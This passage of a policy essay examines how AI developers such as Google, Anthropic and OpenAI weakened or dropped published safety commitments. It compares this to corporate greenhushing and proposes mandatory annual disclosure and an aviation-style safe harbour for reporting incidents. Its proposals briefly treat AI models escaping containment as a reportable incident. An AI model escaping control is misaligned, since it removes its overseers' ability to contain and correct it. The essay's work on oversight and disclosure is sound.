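In February 2025, Google removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, citing global competition for leadership in AI. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model from sophisticated insiders.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework is closer to greenhushing. The company said it would handle persuasion through other policies, but the GPT-5 system card left the subject out, so readers lost the published measurement as well as the commitment.

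There is little evidence on whether lawsuits make AI developers say less, and some of it suggests they say more. On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Two months later it estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the FTC had also begun to question chatbot companies in September, and bad publicity alone might have prompted OpenAI to publish the estimate.

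Researchers could test this by checking how many of its promised test results OpenAI published before and after the states began to sue in June 2026, and comparing the change with the change at other developers. However, the comparison would miss any effect the lawsuits had on the whole industry.

### Retreat or correction

Critics and defenders of Anthropic's rewrite disagree about what the company had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. The defender also concedes that it was easy to think the policy was binding. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying it was binding more than a dozen times. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that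 careless reading wasn't the only source of that impression.

If Anthropic's pledge was binding, dropping it was a retreat. If it was never binding, the new policy is more accurate, but the old one made Anthropic look safer than it was, which is safety-washing by the definition used here even if everyone involved was sincere. Anyone who defends the change as a correction has to accept this criticism of the original policy. Similarly, Danone's decision to stop calling Evian carbon neutral doesn't help customers who had already bought it for that reason.

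A third possibility is that Anthropic made the pledge sincerely because it expected governments to act, and changed its mind when they didn't. It had hoped its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to join in. If this explanation is right, the original pledge should have stated its dependence on government action as prominently as the promise itself.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but that saying so showed more integrity than silently breaking them would have. This seems right. If critics treat an announced withdrawal as harshly as a secret breach, companies have a reason to prefer the secret breach.

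### Making it safer to be candid

A law could require every large developer to publish the same few facts each year, such as how often its models escaped containment, which promised tests it had not run and which commitments it had changed. No developer would then look worse merely for reporting. The British carbon rule suggests that gathering scattered facts in one prominent place can influence companies. Inspectors would need to check the figures. The law would also have to define "escape", because developers would otherwise choose the definition that gave them the lowest count.

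Developers also need a reason to report failures that nobody else has found. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million in penalties if it admits an incident. If it hides the incident, it has a 30 percent chance of getting caught and paying $100 million, so its expected cost is only $30 million. A safe harbour, a rule that protects people who meet certain conditions, could make admission cheaper than hiding the incident by cutting the penalty for a prompt admission to $20 million.

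Aviation has a safe harbour of this kind. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation staff. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but crimes and accidents don't qualify. An AI safe harbour should have similar limits. It could reduce the state's penalties for a developer that promptly reported an escape, while leaving victims free to sue. It shouldn't protect a developer that kept making a claim after learning it was false.

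Confidential reports to a regulator can include details that would help attackers if published. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office and exempts those reports from public-records law. But outsiders can't tell whether the regulator has ignored a confidential warning. Publishing regular totals, and releasing each report once the danger has passed, would reduce that problem.

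The research on greenhushing applies only partly to AI. There are too few AI developers for surveys and word counts to be of much use. Old versions of a safety framework show what a company has dropped, but outsiders also need to know whether its conduct changed. For a promise to pause, most of that evidence is inside the company.
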